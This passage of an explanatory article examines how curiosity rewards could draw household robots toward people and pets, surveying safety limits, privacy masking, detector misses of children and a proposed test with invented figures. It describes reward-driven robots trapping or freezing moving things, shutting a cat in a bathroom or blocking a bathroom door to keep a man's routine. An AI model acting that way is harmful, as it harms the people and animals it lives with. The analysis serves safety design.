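4. Between drives, the program improves its world model and practises in it, with a bonus for situations in which several models disagree. It can try dangerous manoeuvres there without hitting anything.

Disagreement among the models also raises the cost estimate in the second step. A household robot's policy would therefore be drawn to an unfamiliar cat during practice, but the cautious policy would take over sooner around the cat in the real room.

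The car, which received 60 control commands a second, had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres. On average over five training runs, it kept to its constraint throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) replaces the bonus with a quota. The policy must encounter at least a set amount of model uncertainty in each episode, but is otherwise optimized only for the task. If an errand already leads through enough unfamiliar situations, the robot doesn't need to explore further. A quota would limit how long a cat could hold a robot's attention, because the robot would gain nothing by watching once the quota was met. It could still meet the quota by watching the cat, however.

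Vignola and colleagues' race car also stayed within its safety limit in three runs. But they acknowledge that the limit applies to expected total cost, and that somebody has to reset the system by hand after each episode. That kind of reset isn't possible in a family's home, because people can't be returned to their starting positions.

Tyres don't move, so these results say little about people. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a robot to cross a crowd while limiting how far it intruded into zones around people. The zone around each predicted position has the radius

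robot's radius + person's radius + estimated prediction error

The program raises the last term, the estimated error, when a person's actual position is further from the prediction than estimated, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the robot has a radius of 0.2 metres. A man reading, with a radius of 0.3 and an estimated error of 0.1, gets a zone of 0.6 metres. A playing child with a radius of 0.2 and an error of 0.9 gets a larger zone, 1.3 metres, because of the same unpredictability that would attract a curious robot.

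In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 96.93 per cent of runs and collided with somebody in 2.93 per cent. Yao and colleagues then used the trained policy on a real wheeled robot, which moved safely through sparse and dense crowds. Gong and colleagues' robot, which used similar zones, completed seven of ten real runs. It failed the others because of missed obstacles, inaccurate maps of walls and a person who walked faster than it could drive.

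The published tests have not yet included a curious robot that learns among people under such limits. The two robots tested in crowds had no curiosity reward, and the two race cars did not encounter any people.

### Hiding people from the curiosity reward

A maker could also remove the attraction by calculating the intrinsic reward from images with the people hidden. The robot must still see people to avoid hitting them, so it needs two versions of each image. This seems feasible, since *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a system that protects privacy by hiding people, laptops and medicines in an indoor robot's images as it drives.

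The program would have to leave the pixels that show people out of the prediction error that rewards exploration. Blacking people out in the image wouldn't be enough, because a moving black shape is still hard to predict. The world model could still learn from the full image, so the robot would not get worse at predicting where people will walk.

Even then, people leave traces, such as a chair they have moved or a ball that is still rolling. A worse problem is that whenever the detector fails, the person counts towards the reward again. If the detector fails mostly when a child is half hidden behind the sofa, the robot could learn to look for children behind sofas.

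### Limits on time and place

A time budget would stop the robot from following people at a distance, which a distance limit allows. The maker might allow ten minutes a day near people beyond what the robot's errands require. But a robot that maximises its reward will spend those minutes where it gets the most reward, which in the example is with the playing child. A separate budget for each person would limit this, but the robot would have to recognise everyone and keep a record of them.

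Exploring only in empty rooms keeps the robot away from people, as long as nobody walks in. In a busy home, that may leave very little time to explore, and the robot wouldn't learn how to pass somebody in a narrow hall. It also has to allow for people it can't see yet. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022) describes a planner that looks for places where somebody might suddenly appear. The planner kept a robot further from a person coming round a corner, though it sometimes mistook a wall for a passage.

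A robot can explore in simulation without putting anyone at risk. But simulated toddlers behave only in ways their programmers imagined, and a robot that learns to approach them may go on to approach real toddlers in homes.

The maker could also turn curiosity off before the sale. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a weight on the intrinsic reward, β, that shrinks over time, and warns that a lasting bonus may lead the robot away from the best way of doing its task. If the maker sets β to zero and freezes the policy on the day of the sale, the robot will keep choosing the actions that the bonus used to reward. The maker has to keep training it with the task reward alone until it stops choosing them. The robot then also loses its reason to investigate what is different about its new home.

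If the robot asks permission, an adult can keep it out of the nursery, but a toddler or a dog can't answer. If the owner says yes only half the time, a robot rewarded for prediction error might also ask just to hear an answer it can't predict. A fixed program should therefore decide when the robot asks.

### Processing images on the robot

Processing images on the robot can keep pictures of people from leaving the home, but it doesn't stop the robot from following them. Data-protection law may still apply to the data the maker collects instead of pictures, and that data can also be revealing. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) examined the maps, labels and descriptions of objects that robots send to other programs, and found that a more abstract description isn't always more private. In one simulated task, the robot had to go to an object. When the message gave a target region instead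 of the object's name, a score for guessing the kind of object fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time.

*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* reports a survey in which 66 per cent of participants would not let robots clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Participants preferred that the robot capture images at low resolution rather than process them afterwards, and some of their choices clustered at 16 by 16 pixels or fewer.

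At this resolution, the robot may no longer recognise a child. If the camera has a vertical field of view of 90 degrees, it covers six metres from top to bottom at a distance of three metres, so a toddler 80 centimetres tall takes up about two of the 16 rows of pixels. A depth sensor could still help the robot avoid the toddler, and participants considered depth images more private than ordinary ones.

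### Robots rewarded for avoiding surprise

Reversing the reward might seem to solve the problem. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for situations that have been common so far in the episode:

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the estimated probability of situation s. This is the logarithmic novelty reward with its sign reversed. In one video game, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. In a maze with pursuers, it learned to reach a room they couldn't enter, once it also had a bonus for exploring. A household robot with this reward might leave the living room whenever the children came in.

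It might also try to make the children or the cat more predictable. Suppose the robot's record of each situation includes which of four rooms the cat is in, and the cat uses all four equally. Uncertainty about the cat's position then lowers the robot's reward by an average of 2 bits per observation. If the robot shuts the cat in the bathroom, this loss eventually falls almost to zero. But if the record contains only what the camera sees at that moment, the robot can avoid the loss just as well by facing a wall. Berseth and colleagues likewise note that what the agent can observe strongly influences its behaviour.

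*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared agents in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving dots, which an agent could stop by tagging. An agent that avoided surprise only in what it saw often stayed in the empty room. Another agent, which kept track of things out of sight and was rewarded for keeping its beliefs about them stable, went looking for the dots and stopped them. In a 3D room, this second agent approached a bouncing box and froze it, while a related version pinned the box against a wall.

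Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a fence around a goat so that it knows where the goat is. They warn that without safeguards, such an agent may learn to "trap or destroy" living things around it. When an agent was rewarded only for gaining information about where things were, it mostly watched them without interfering.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast with simulated butterflies. An agent that avoided surprise caught the butterflies because that stopped them from moving about, while an agent that sought surprise left them free. Furutanpey and Dustdar's curious agent also caught butterflies, because its record included how many were left, so each catch produced something new.

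A robot that avoids surprise could discourage people from changing their habits. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which is about influencing people's energy use, treats minimising the agent's surprise as equivalent to minimising day-to-day changes in that use. Similarly, if a man usually goes to the kitchen in the morning, a household robot might block the bathroom door to keep him to that routine.

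*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tested simulated agents in grid worlds with fatal dangers and suggests that balancing curiosity with a drive for control could make exploration safer. In the goat example, though, the problem is the agent's control over the animal.

### A child under a blanket

Distance limits, time budgets and masks all depend on detecting people, and detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found this for all 24 of the best methods it tested. It suggests that children are harder to detect because they are small and often run, play or bend down. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), eight detectors had an average miss rate 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

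Detectors are worse at finding people who are partly hidden. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors and found that their performance fell markedly once more than half of a person was hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding the lower body reduces detection the most, and that detectors also miss people more often when their legs are together, as when they stand still. These studies used street scenes, so the results may differ indoors.

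Missed detections can matter more than errors in position. The detector in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) found only 43 and 26 per cent of the pedestrians in two outdoor scenes filmed from above. A robot near the floor has a very different view, but even occasional misses can make a badly designed limit fail. Suppose a robot takes ten images a second, moves at 0.3 metres per second and stops whenever it detects a child within two metres. If it misses the child in one image out of ten, it moves forward three centimetres every second and is only one metre from the child after about 33 seconds. Keeping the robot stopped for several seconds after the last detection would prevent this.

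That wouldn't help if the child was already under a blanket when the robot came in. The robot has seen few moving blankets and can't predict what this one will do, so its rewards for novelty and prediction error are both high. The limit therefore doesn't protect the child when the robot is most strongly attracted to them.

A robot following a safer rule would treat anything that moves by itself as alive until the robot has good evidence that it isn't. It would then also keep two metres away from the curtain, which does little harm, and might wait a long time for a robot vacuum to leave the hall. The rule still fails if the child has fallen asleep under the blanket, so the robot also has to move slowly near anything soft on the floor and stop at the first touch.

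A detector trained on cats and dogs may also fail to recognise a friend's ferret, which is most novel to the robot on its first visit. The rule about movement would protect the ferret when it runs, but not an animal that sits still, such as a tortoise. An owner could show the robot a new pet before letting them meet, but this relies on the owner remembering to do it.

### A test that a maker could run

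A maker could test whether curiosity attracts robots to living things by training two groups of robots identically, except that only one group gets an intrinsic reward. Two groups are needed because a finished robot would keep its habits even if the reward were turned off. Each robot would then spend hour-long sessions in a room with an adult, a dog, a mechanical toy and a screen, all equally easy to reach. The maker would swap the positions of the four between sessions, and the dog would be free to leave.

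The results might look like this, in minutes per hour that the robot spent within two metres after approaching by itself:

| Target | With intrinsic reward | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Dog | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Mechanical toy | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Screen | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With these invented figures, curiosity more than doubles the robot's time near the adult, but it adds almost as much time near the toy. The robot would be attracted to moving objects in general, and the maker would have little evidence that living things especially attract it.

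The time a robot spends near a person or animal doesn't show what it does there. Rhinehart and colleagues separately measured how often moving things were visible to the agent and how often it had stopped or trapped them, and compared the agent with one that acted at random. A robot's maker could likewise record how long the camera pointed at a dog and how often the robot blocked the dog's way or shut a door on it.

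The test should run for several weeks, because an attraction based on learning progress should fade while one based on raw prediction error may not. It also needs several separately trained robots in each group, since a hundred sessions with one robot would show only what that robot happened to learn.

The maker should then repeat the test with the safety limits switched on, and add a child-sized dummy that moves under a blanket. If the robot keeps its distance from the adult but drives up to the blanket, its limits depend too heavily on the detector.
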